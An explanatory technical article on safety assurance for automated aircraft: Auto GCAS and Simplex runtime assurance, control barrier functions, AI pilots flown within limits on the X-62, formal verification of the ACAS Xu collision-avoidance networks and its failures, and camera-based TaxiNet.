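In the 30-degree dive, a recovery that starts below 237 metres comes too late, and one that starts above 387 metres is a nuisance. The combined errors in the position, the map and the prediction have to fit within the 150 metres between these heights. In the 5-degree dive the gap is only 26 metres, so an altitude error of 30 metres could cause either a needless fly-up or a crash. The requirements therefore include terrain data accurate enough for both safe and nuisance-free operation.

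The formula assumes constant speed, although a dive adds speed and a hard pull reduces it. It also assumes that the jet reaches 5 g instantly and can roll level in one second, which may be too short if the jet is upside down. It leaves out wind and the weight of fuel and weapons. Finally, it assumes flat ground. The jet travels about 680 metres forward during the recovery, so if the ground rises one metre in ten, the ground below the jet will be about 68 metres higher by the time it levels off, and will still be rising ahead.

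### Thirteen pilots and twelve aircraft

The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch has credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. That count comes from the system's maker, as Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, which may be an older total. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives that the Air Force, as quoted by Shapiro, forecast the system would save over the F-16's remaining service.

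The laboratory also predicts that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths that happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of all F-16 deaths, so the system could in principle prevent nearly three quarters of the total.

The flight tests support some optimism. By autumn 2010 the testers had recorded 1,670 automatic fly-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would be below about 0.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The fly-ups were probably not typical, because test crews plan their dives and fly carefully maintained aircraft.

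Evidence from service is harder to judge because neither Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* nor the laboratory's page gives the number of needless fly-ups, the number of crashes that the system failed to prevent, or the hours flown with it. The saves are well founded where a cockpit recording shows what happened, but the number of saves alone is not enough to calculate a success rate.

A similar gap once affected the programme. The Air Force had halted it in the 1990s based on accident data. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003, he found that the study he had been given "did not have denominators", so he obtained the flying hours and recalculated the accident rates. They showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, and this finding helped revive the system.

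An F-16V without Auto GCAS disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a training mission in January 2026. After the crash, lawmakers pressed the air force to install the system faster. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). A former F-16 instructor pointed out in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that Auto GCAS takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer, so it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

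### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS follows a general design that engineers have called the Simplex architecture since the 1990s. An untrusted controller, which on the F-16 is the pilot, normally operates the system. A monitor tracks the system, and a switching rule determines whether the untrusted controller or a trusted backup is in control.

The safety argument, like the integrity theorem for seL4, doesn't depend on how the untrusted part works. Engineers could replace the pilot with a neural network, or update that network every week, without verifying the monitor and the backup again. They would still want the network to be reasonably safe. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as added protection, and advise against using it where a simple controller would do, because it adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

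### States from which the backup can recover

The switching rule must define exactly when it is too late. Let A be the set of allowed states, such as every state in which the jet is above the ground. The jet can be in A now even though a crash is already unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It has not hit the wall, but no driver could prevent the collision.

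The useful set is smaller. Call it R, for recoverable:

> R = { x : if the backup takes over in state x, the system stays in A from then on }

The rule is to switch before the next step can leave R. If x is the present state, u is the command from the untrusted controller, and F(x, u) is the state that the command would lead to one step later, then:

> if F(x, u) is in R, carry out u; otherwise, use the backup

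Suppose the diving jet's computers run a check every tenth of a second, and the jet loses 10 metres between checks. At 250 metres, the jet will be at 240 metres by the next check, which is above the 237 metres it needs to avoid the ground, so the pilot keeps control. At 240 metres, the jet would be at 230 metres by the next check, which is too low, so the backup takes over immediately, with 3 metres to spare.

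If the prediction is right, a system that starts in R never leaves it, because at each step either the command leads to another state in R or the backup takes over from a state in R. In the second case, the definition of R guarantees that the backup can continue safely, so the next state is also in R.

The size of R depends on the backup. A jet flying towards a narrow peak might be too close to climb over it but still able to turn away. The F-16's system has only one manoeuvre, so it cannot use that escape. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft evaluate three or more manoeuvres, and a related system that prevents collisions between fighters evaluates nine.

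Engineers can work out R in advance for a simple machine, but this is often impractical for an aircraft with many changing quantities, so Auto GCAS simulates the recovery in flight. A simulation covers only a limited time, so it has to end in a condition known to be safe beyond that time. For example, a car can stop, a quadcopter can hover, and a fixed-wing drone can circle in clear air until its fuel runs out.

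### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The system does nothing until the last moment and then applies the whole recovery, which suits a fighter but would be unpleasant in a passenger car. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. A filter then accepts only commands that satisfy:

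> dh/dt ≥ −α( h )

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. The inequality therefore lets the system approach the edge quickly when it is far away, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all once it gets there. The quadcopter's filter used a step-by-step version of this inequality.

Choosing h takes care. For a car heading towards a wall, distance alone will not work, because the pedals change the car's speed and only later its distance. If d is the distance, v is the speed and b is the strongest possible braking, a suitable choice is h = 2bd − v², which is zero when the car can only just stop in time. With an acceleration of u, the inequality becomes:

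> 2v · ( b + u ) ≤ α( h )

Suppose b is 8 metres per second squared, the car is travelling at 20 metres a second, and α(h) is equal to h. The filter would then set these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 400 | 2 |
| 40 m | 240 | −2 |
| 30 m | 80 | −6 |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 (full braking) |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the driver gave. A Simplex switch would let the driver accelerate freely until the car was about 25 metres from the wall, and then the switch would brake as hard as possible. The barrier is gentler because it intervenes earlier, so a fighter pilot flying low might find it more of a nuisance. Engineers can adjust α to make it act later and more sharply.

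As with the quadcopter's filter, there must always be a permitted command. In this example there always is, because full braking always satisfies the inequality. For a complicated aircraft, the hardest part of the method is finding a function that guarantees a permitted command.

### A machine-checked proof of the switch

The short argument for the switching rule assumed that the monitor checks every step. A real monitor takes samples, and the untrusted controller can do anything between them. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA, proves a version of the argument that allows for this, and a theorem prover checked the proof.

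In their model, S is the safety property, M is the condition that the monitor checks, and τ is the longest time between checks. While M holds, the untrusted controller runs for at most τ before the next check. When M fails, the backup takes over. To prove that S always holds, an engineer chooses a further condition G, which describes states that the backup can handle, and then proves three statements:

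- At the start, S holds, and so does either M or G.
- If S holds and the untrusted controller runs until the next check, S still holds, and so does either M or G.
- If the backup starts when G holds, S holds for as long as the backup runs.

The second statement concerns an unexamined controller, so it can only be proved with some external limit on what that controller can do. In one NASA example, one drone follows another, and the limit is that both always fly between a minimum and a maximum speed. The backup brakes to the minimum speed.

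Suppose, for illustration, that the speeds are 10 and 20 metres a second, braking is 5 metres per second squared, and the drones must stay 30 metres apart. In the worst case, the follower is flying at 20 and the leader at 10. Braking to the leader's speed takes two seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 10 metres. If the monitor checks once a second, the gap can shrink by another 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch once the gap is down to 50 metres.

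While working on this proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that τ also needed an upper limit, equal to the time the follower takes to brake from its maximum speed to its minimum. An engineer can check that requirement on a real drone. The proof also assumes that the backup is trustworthy and that the monitor receives accurate state data. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many practical difficulties of installing such a system in an industrial product.

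One of those difficulties is translating a correct monitoring rule into correct code. NASA uses a language called Copilot (unrelated to Microsoft's AI assistant) to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers, and a compiler translates them into C. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) built a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C code gives the same outputs as the original. Running it on Copilot's own test examples exposed several compiler bugs. For instance, the function that returns the sign of a number should return 0 for zero, but the C version returned 1. Copilot's developers have fixed these bugs. The tool cannot show that the original rule was the right one to monitor.

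### An industry standard

Aircraft regulators normally expect evidence about how developers wrote and tested each piece of software. A neural network or a cheap commercial autopilot may have no such evidence. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, a drone standard that offers another route. Developers can surround the part that lacks this evidence with parts that have it. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the standard's second edition, which they were helping to write.

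The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. Between them are a safety monitor and a switch. An input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use them. All the trusted parts need the same level of assurance that the complex function would have needed on its own, but engineers can apply that requirement to something much simpler.

The standard's most useful idea is coverage. The developer lists the conditions in which the complex function is meant to work, such as a range of speeds. Across all of these conditions, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid the drone to operate there.

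This reveals gaps only for dangers the developer has described. A delivery drone could have full coverage for speed, height and distance from obstacles and still land beside the paramedics, because no monitor was set up to detect them.

### Limits around AI pilots

The US Air Force flies AI pilots on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that carries a human crew. In Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, the head of the Air Force Test Pilot School says the aircraft can run immature software that may perform badly, because its built-in boundaries mean the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk".

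Engineers have also tried barrier functions on the X-62, in a system called Guardrails. It limits the pilot's commands for roll rate and load factor, the number of g the aircraft pulls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the system completed all 14 test points in a week of flights, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. According to Aerospace America, the limits covered altitude, g and a geofence. Deliberate attempts to break the limits test the system harder than normal flying does, but a few pilots in one week can't try everything an AI pilot might do.

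The pilot in those flights was human. In July 2025 the company 3Laws Robotics and the Test Pilot School began to extend Guardrails to AI pilots. In the first phase they connected it to an AI pilot in a simulator, where Guardrails kept the aircraft safe even during unsafe manoeuvres. Flight tests were to follow.

AI pilots have meanwhile taken on harder tasks. The Aviationist (2026) reported in February that the X-62 had flown with an AI agent trained to evade missiles. According to Kohler, an agent in a programme called HAVE HEAT used live infrared data in April to steer the jet towards another aircraft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the X-62 made 27 autonomous intercepts on eight flights in one of the year's experiments. Bennet (2026) writes in the news site Executive Gov that the aircraft follows the AI's commands "within user limits".

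These flights are good evidence that an AI pilot can do useful work inside fixed limits, but weaker evidence that the limits would be enough on their own, because the crew on board also monitor safety and could take over if both the AI and the limits failed.

### When the approach fails

Some situations have no safe fallback. Auto GCAS does not act when the jet is flying too slowly, because a pull-up at that speed could cause a loss of control. Instead, it warns the pilot that the speed is too low for a recovery. Two dangers can also require opposite responses. A fighter that climbs to avoid the ground may climb into another aircraft, and a drone that turns away from a hill may cross a geofence. One NASA design deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even if the drone may then break a less important limit. An integrated system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids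 both dangers, but it costs much more to develop.

The Air Force has an integrated system of this kind for fighters. The software passed its flight tests in 2017, but according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the fighters had no suitable data link for sharing their positions, so the monitor lacked the data to determine when to use the backup manoeuvres.

A monitor can also check the wrong condition, or check the right one badly. Auto GCAS's check is fairly simple because it compares a path with a map. Writing a monitor for a neural network that interprets camera images is much harder, because there may be no simple test of whether the network has interpreted them correctly.

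Even if the rule is correct, a switch can come too late when the model behind the prediction is too optimistic. If the diving jet managed only 4 g instead of 5, it would need 282 metres to recover, and a switch at 240 metres would be 42 metres too low. Engineers can protect against this by predicting a range of possible paths that allows for wind, delays and a weaker pull, and switching as soon as the worst predicted path touches the ground. A wider range makes the switch happen earlier and interrupt pilots who were in no danger more often. The 1.5-second limit therefore also restricts how much uncertainty the designers of Auto GCAS can allow for.

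False data can make every part of the design fail at once. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a stored map, so a jet with a false position, like the yacht's, would compare its path with the wrong piece of ground. The map could also be out of date. Hobbs and colleagues mention that a failed navigation unit could even lead the system to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. To prevent this, the system tests its hardware and software, and does not start a recovery if it finds a fault in something it depends on.

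Such tests can include checking that each component is still sending signals and that each value is within a reasonable range. The false angle on the Qantas flight would have passed both checks. Even when a test finds a fault, the system leaves the flying to the pilot. That is sensible in an F-16 with an alert pilot, but an aircraft with only an AI pilot would be left under the control of the software that the backup was meant to restrain.

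## A collision-avoidance network checked by proof

Auto GCAS keeps an untrusted controller within limits without examining how it works. If the controller is a small neural network, a computer can also examine the network and prove statements about its outputs. In 2017, researchers proved more than a hundred statements about the networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. In 2022, other researchers found encounters in which the same networks steer the aircraft into a near-collision.

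### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu precomputed the best advisory for a huge number of situations and stored the results in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers. The developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table, which cut the memory to less than 3 megabytes.

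The system has seven inputs. "Drone" here means the aircraft that carries ACAS Xu, and "intruder" means the other one.

| Input | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the aircraft | ρ | 0 to 60,760 feet (18.5 km) |
| Direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's nose | θ | −π to π radians |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the drone's | ψ | −π to π radians |
| Speed of the drone | v_own | 100 to 1,200 feet a second |
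| Speed of the intruder | v_int | 0 to 1,200 feet a second |
| Time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height | τ | Nine values from 0 to 100 seconds |
| Previous advisory | | Five possibilities |

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3.

The developers trained a separate network for each combination of τ and the previous advisory, which makes 45. Each network takes the other five inputs and calculates a score for each advisory, and the drone follows the advisory with the lowest score. Inside each network are 300 units in six layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It passes the total on if the total is positive, and otherwise passes on zero:

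> output = max( 0, total )

Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

### Two of the ten properties

The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give a bad advisory for an input that no simulation included. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that should hold for every input in a stated range.

Property 8 concerns a drone whose last advisory was a weak left turn and which will stay vertically separated from the intruder for another 100 seconds. The intruder is behind the drone, to its right, and flying in nearly the same direction. The next advisory must be either weak left again or clear of conflict.

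Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. As inequalities, its conditions are:

> 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
>
> −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
>
> ψ ≥ 3.10
>
> v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

Whenever all of these conditions hold, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The limits on θ put the intruder within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead. Since π radians is a half-turn, a ψ of at least 3.10 means the aircraft are flying in almost exactly opposite directions.

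### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds.

Without the ReLUs, every unit would be a linear equation, and the simplex method, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, could determine whether the property holds. A ReLU is either on, when its output equals its total, or off, when its output is zero. It is linear in each case, though not overall. A program could therefore solve every combination of on and off separately, but 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number.

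Reluplex avoids most of this work by postponing the splits. It temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its total, and repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times.

A network with two units, taken from Katz and colleagues' paper, is small enough to check by hand. The input is x. One unit, the "plus" unit, receives x, and the "minus" unit receives −x. The output y is the sum of the two:

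> y = max( 0, x ) + max( 0, −x )

Suppose the property is that y stays below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a violation, meaning an x in that range for which y is at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and makes these repairs:

| Repair | x | Plus unit (total → output) | Minus unit (total → output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 0.5, and the plus unit's output with it | 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 |
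| Raise the plus unit's total to match its output | 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise x to match that total | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0 → 0 | 0.5 |
| Lower the minus unit's total to −x | 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | −0.5 → 0 | 0.5 |

Everything now agrees, so x = 0.5 breaks the property, and Reluplex has found it without splitting either unit.

Now suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output can be as high as 1, so these limits alone show only that y is at most 2. Splitting the plus unit settles the matter:

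- If the plus unit is on, x is at least 0 and the unit's output is x. The minus unit's total is then zero or negative, so its output is 0. Therefore y = x, which is at most 1.
- If the plus unit is off, x is at most 0 and the unit's output is 0. The minus unit's total is then zero or positive, so its output is −x. Therefore y = −x, which is at most 1.

No violation is possible, so the property holds. Two cases were enough, rather than four, because splitting the plus unit also determined the state of the minus unit. The two cases also show that this network's output equals its input only when x is not negative, not always, as the paper says.

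On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often determined all the others. But Katz and colleagues proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

### Which properties held

Some properties apply to many of the 45 networks and others to only one. The times are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
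|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
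| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large separation in height after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
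| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

The finished checks were slow, taking about ten days of computing, but Reluplex still outperformed general-purpose solvers. It answered all eight simpler test questions about two of the networks, while the best of five other solvers answered three within the four-hour limit.

The two failures had different causes. Property 8 exposed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. The developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. When property 2 failed, Katz and colleagues concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning for a while even though the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, and it took an engineer's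 judgement to establish that.

Katz and colleagues also tested whether small errors in the inputs could alter the advisory in five chosen situations. In three, the advisory stayed the same for every change of up to 0.1 in each input, the largest they tried. In the other two, a change of 0.05 or less was enough to alter it. These are proofs about tolerance to bad data, but each covers only inputs close to one situation.

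### Faster tools and larger networks

Researchers have compared tools of this kind in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a round that included 186 checks of the ACAS Xu properties, each limited to 116 seconds. Three of the seven tools completed all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

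One of the three, nnenum, finished most checks in one to three seconds. The results appear to be listed in order of property. If they are, nnenum proved property 6 in under 5 seconds, compared with 50 hours for Reluplex. Part of the speedup came from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false.

The fastest tools now save splits by using sloping limits. When a unit's total z lies between −1 and 1, its output is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. For the two-unit network this gives:

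> plus unit's output ≤ ( x + 1 ) / 2
>
> minus unit's output ≤ ( −x + 1 ) / 2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1, which proves the property without any split. Larger networks still need splits, but far fewer, and graphics processors can calculate the limits for many cases at once.

The check is now routine enough that MathWorks includes it as an exercise for its commercial software, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original method to convolutional networks, a type common in image processing.

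The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered all 18 questions about it. Factors other than size also make networks hard to verify. The same tool answered only 62.5 per cent of the questions about two image networks of a different design, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

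### Correct advisories that end in a near-collision

Property 3 held on every network checked, but it gives little protection against a collision. It applies only when the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet a second or more. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. The network correctly advises a turn, but too late to help, because a strong turn moves the drone only about 7 metres sideways in that time.

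Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory from a single network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which an advisory turns the drone and the turn changes the inputs that determine the next advisory. Each advisory also determines which network the system uses next.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the closed loop safe under the easiest possible conditions: perfect sensors, a drone that follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. A near-collision means the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and not separated in height.

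Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near-collisions. They divided them into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and last advisory, and then repeated two steps for each group:

- Calculate where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier.
- Run the networks to find which of those earlier positions would really have produced the advisory in question, and discard the rest.

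If the search rules out every earlier position, the near-collisions in that group cannot happen. If it instead reaches back to a moment when the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a complete encounter that ends in a near-collision.

A group contains infinitely many positions, so Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs, for example to steps of 500 feet. One run of a network then covers every position that rounds to the same values. A proof by this method applies only to a drone that rounds its inputs in the same way. However, they could replay any dangerous encounter they found on the original networks without rounding.

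They usually found a dangerous encounter in less than a minute, and the replays confirmed that the original system was unsafe. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone from behind. The drone is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the system turns it back into that path. In another, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. Both values mean directly behind the drone, but the input jumps from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

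### How much the dangerous encounters matter

The developers' simulations had put the chance of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000, but these included sensor errors, so they could not show whether the errors or the system caused the near-collisions. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, so sensor errors could not have caused the faults they found. They did not analyse the original table, so some of the faults may predate the compression.

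They also ran random simulations under the same easy conditions. About one encounter in 88,000 ended in a near-collision when the aircraft stayed at the same height, and about one in 21 million when they started at different heights and the gap was closing. Simulation alone would have found some of the faults, but it missed the more extreme ones. In 150 million simulations with a closing height gap, no drone in a near-collision was flying faster than 343 feet a second, whereas the backward search found a case at 964.

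The encounter with the intruder behind shows that a system can reduce the total number of near-collisions and still cause one that would not otherwise have happened. This is a weakness of the usual measure for such systems, the number of near-collisions prevented overall, by which a defender could call a few rare failures acceptable. The designers of Auto GCAS, who put "do no harm" first, would have had to treat such a case as a fault.

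Closed-loop proof is possible in narrower conditions. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second, and the proof took 32 minutes. It leaves out most unmanned aircraft, because 1,000 feet a second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises. Bak and Tran suggest that a drone could round its inputs in flight, so that the proof would apply to the real system. The advisories would usually become slightly less accurate, but the system would be much easier to check.

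An earlier team used 227 processor-hours to prove that a simplified system related to ACAS Xu was safe at one fixed pair of speeds. Bak and Tran's method covered the same speeds in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor-hours. The older method could also allow for sensor errors and slow pilots. Bak and Tran's did not, so their faster proof rests on stronger assumptions.

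### Proofs that rounding can break

Reluplex's reasoning is correct for exact numbers, but computers usually store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Exact fractions would avoid such errors but make the calculation at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues therefore used rounded arithmetic and regularly checked the accumulated error. They acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee correct answers.

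The competition results suggest that Reluplex made mistakes. It reported that property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks and held on one, but the 2025 results list three of the 36 as proved. Rounding is a plausible explanation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, mention earlier reports that Reluplex occasionally gave wrong answers on large sets of tests.

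Jia and Rinard produced such errors deliberately, using image classifiers and a different verifier. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter its classification. They then took the permitted change that came closest to altering it and added random changes of less than a millionth. Rounding errors inside the network then caused it to misclassify the picture, which the verifier had proved impossible. Programs that run the same network in different ways round differently, so each needed its own pictures.

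For ACAS Xu, this is probably a smaller problem than the closed loop. The errors matter only when two advisories have almost identical scores, and ordinary sensor errors are far larger. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can look for ones that produce nearly tied scores.

One remedy is sound arithmetic, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the true value always lies between them. PyRAT, which does this, answered 185 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks in the 2025 competition, so the extra computation is practical for networks of this size. Jia and Rinard stress that the limits must also allow for rounding in the network as it runs on the real machine. They also mention another solution, which is to use a network that avoids floating-point arithmetic.

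A verifier can also contain ordinary bugs. The competition included 50 properties deliberately designed to be false, with counterexamples that are hard to find. CORA reported proofs of 18 of them, and NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, reported 12. Under one of the two scoring rules, both tools earned points for these wrong answers.

A proof certificate, which records the steps of the verifier's proof so that a small, separate program can check them, would expose such mistakes. A counterexample needs no certificate, because anyone can run the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. For the two-unit network, the certificate could be the two sloping lines and the instruction to add them. Kaulen and colleagues describe compulsory certificates as a longer-term goal for the competition. A certificate written in exact arithmetic would expose a verifier's mistakes,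 but not a difference in rounding on the drone's computer.

### Five inputs with a clear meaning

ACAS Xu was unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are quantities that engineers already use, so "directly ahead and approaching" can be written as a short list of inequalities. A near-collision has an agreed definition in feet. The network's output could also be checked against the original table, which helped to confirm that the failure of property 8 was a fault in the network.

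The five inputs are estimates, however, so if the position from satellite navigation is false, the network may give an advisory that is correct for its inputs but wrong for the aircraft's actual situation.

Even the first step is difficult for a network that takes camera images. The largest network in the competition takes 150,528 numbers, one for each colour value in a picture, and no list of inequalities on those numbers expresses "an aircraft is ahead". The questions about this network were therefore whether small changes to the pixels of particular pictures could alter their classification.

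## A taxiing aircraft guided by a camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. It receives pictures from a camera on the right wing, rather than the few numbers that ACAS Xu receives. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres (the cross-track error) and the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline (the heading error). A simple hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

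DARPA used the task in its Assured Autonomy programme, which looked for ways to guarantee the safety of machines with components whose behaviour is learned from data. Several research groups have since tried different methods on versions of TaxiNet, so the methods can be compared on one system, which is rare.

### No formula for a runway

The desired behaviour is easy to write down. If p is the cross-track error, Boeing's main requirement is:

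> G ( | p | ≤ 1.5 )

As with other networks that take camera images, the difficulty is describing the input. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that a description for TaxiNet would have to define every combination of pixel values that looks like a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) A colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels contains 216,000 numbers, and a passing cloud changes nearly all of them.

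Shrinking the images does not make it practical to check every possible input. One version of TaxiNet uses grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in half would give 2¹²⁸ boxes to check, a 39-digit number, and most boxes would contain no image resembling a runway. Proofs about small changes to particular images, like those in the verification competition, do not cover skid marks or changes in lighting.

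The output is also hard to verify, because an estimate is correct if it is close to the aircraft's true position, which is not an input to the network. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that tools which examine only a network's inputs and outputs cannot verify such a requirement. Researchers have therefore replaced the camera with something they can analyse.

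### Searching a simulator for failures

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used pictures from the flight simulator X-Plane. Their program, VerifAI, chose the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds while the program checked a version of Boeing's requirement that allows for a bad start:

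> F≤10 G ( | p | ≤ 1.5 )

The aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. VerifAI also calculates how close each run came to breaking the rule, so it can concentrate later runs on conditions that nearly caused a failure.

In more than 4,000 runs with random conditions, TaxiNet met the rule 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. Some runs started 8 metres from the line or at 30 degrees to it, but the researchers had chosen the limits so that the aircraft could always recover. When they repeated failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft always met the rule, so the network had caused the failures.

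Two causes were fairly obvious. The light was too dim in the early morning, and another runway crossed the first about 1,450 metres along, interrupting its markings. The poor results on cloudless afternoons were more puzzling, because the pictures were bright and clear. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

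They then retrained the network with the same number of pictures as before, chosen in three different ways:

| Training pictures | Met the rule | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| More from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last network still typically strayed several metres near the crossing, and it did worse than the previous two on the rest of the runway. A rate of 0.5 per cent in 30-second runs amounts to one departure from the runway every 100 minutes. Fremont and colleagues say that this version is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

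### A second network that produces the pictures

Katz, Corso and colleagues replaced the camera with a generator, a neural network that produces a plausible picture for any given position and heading. They trained it on 10,000 images from the X-Plane flight simulator, all from a single 200-metre stretch of runway. A second network learned to distinguish the generator's pictures from the simulator's, and the generator improved until the pictures were hard to tell apart.

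The generator also takes two numbers that account for differences between pictures from the same position, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gives a network with four inputs instead of 128. A network verifier can analyse this smaller-input network, and a proof about all values of the four inputs covers every picture the generator can produce.

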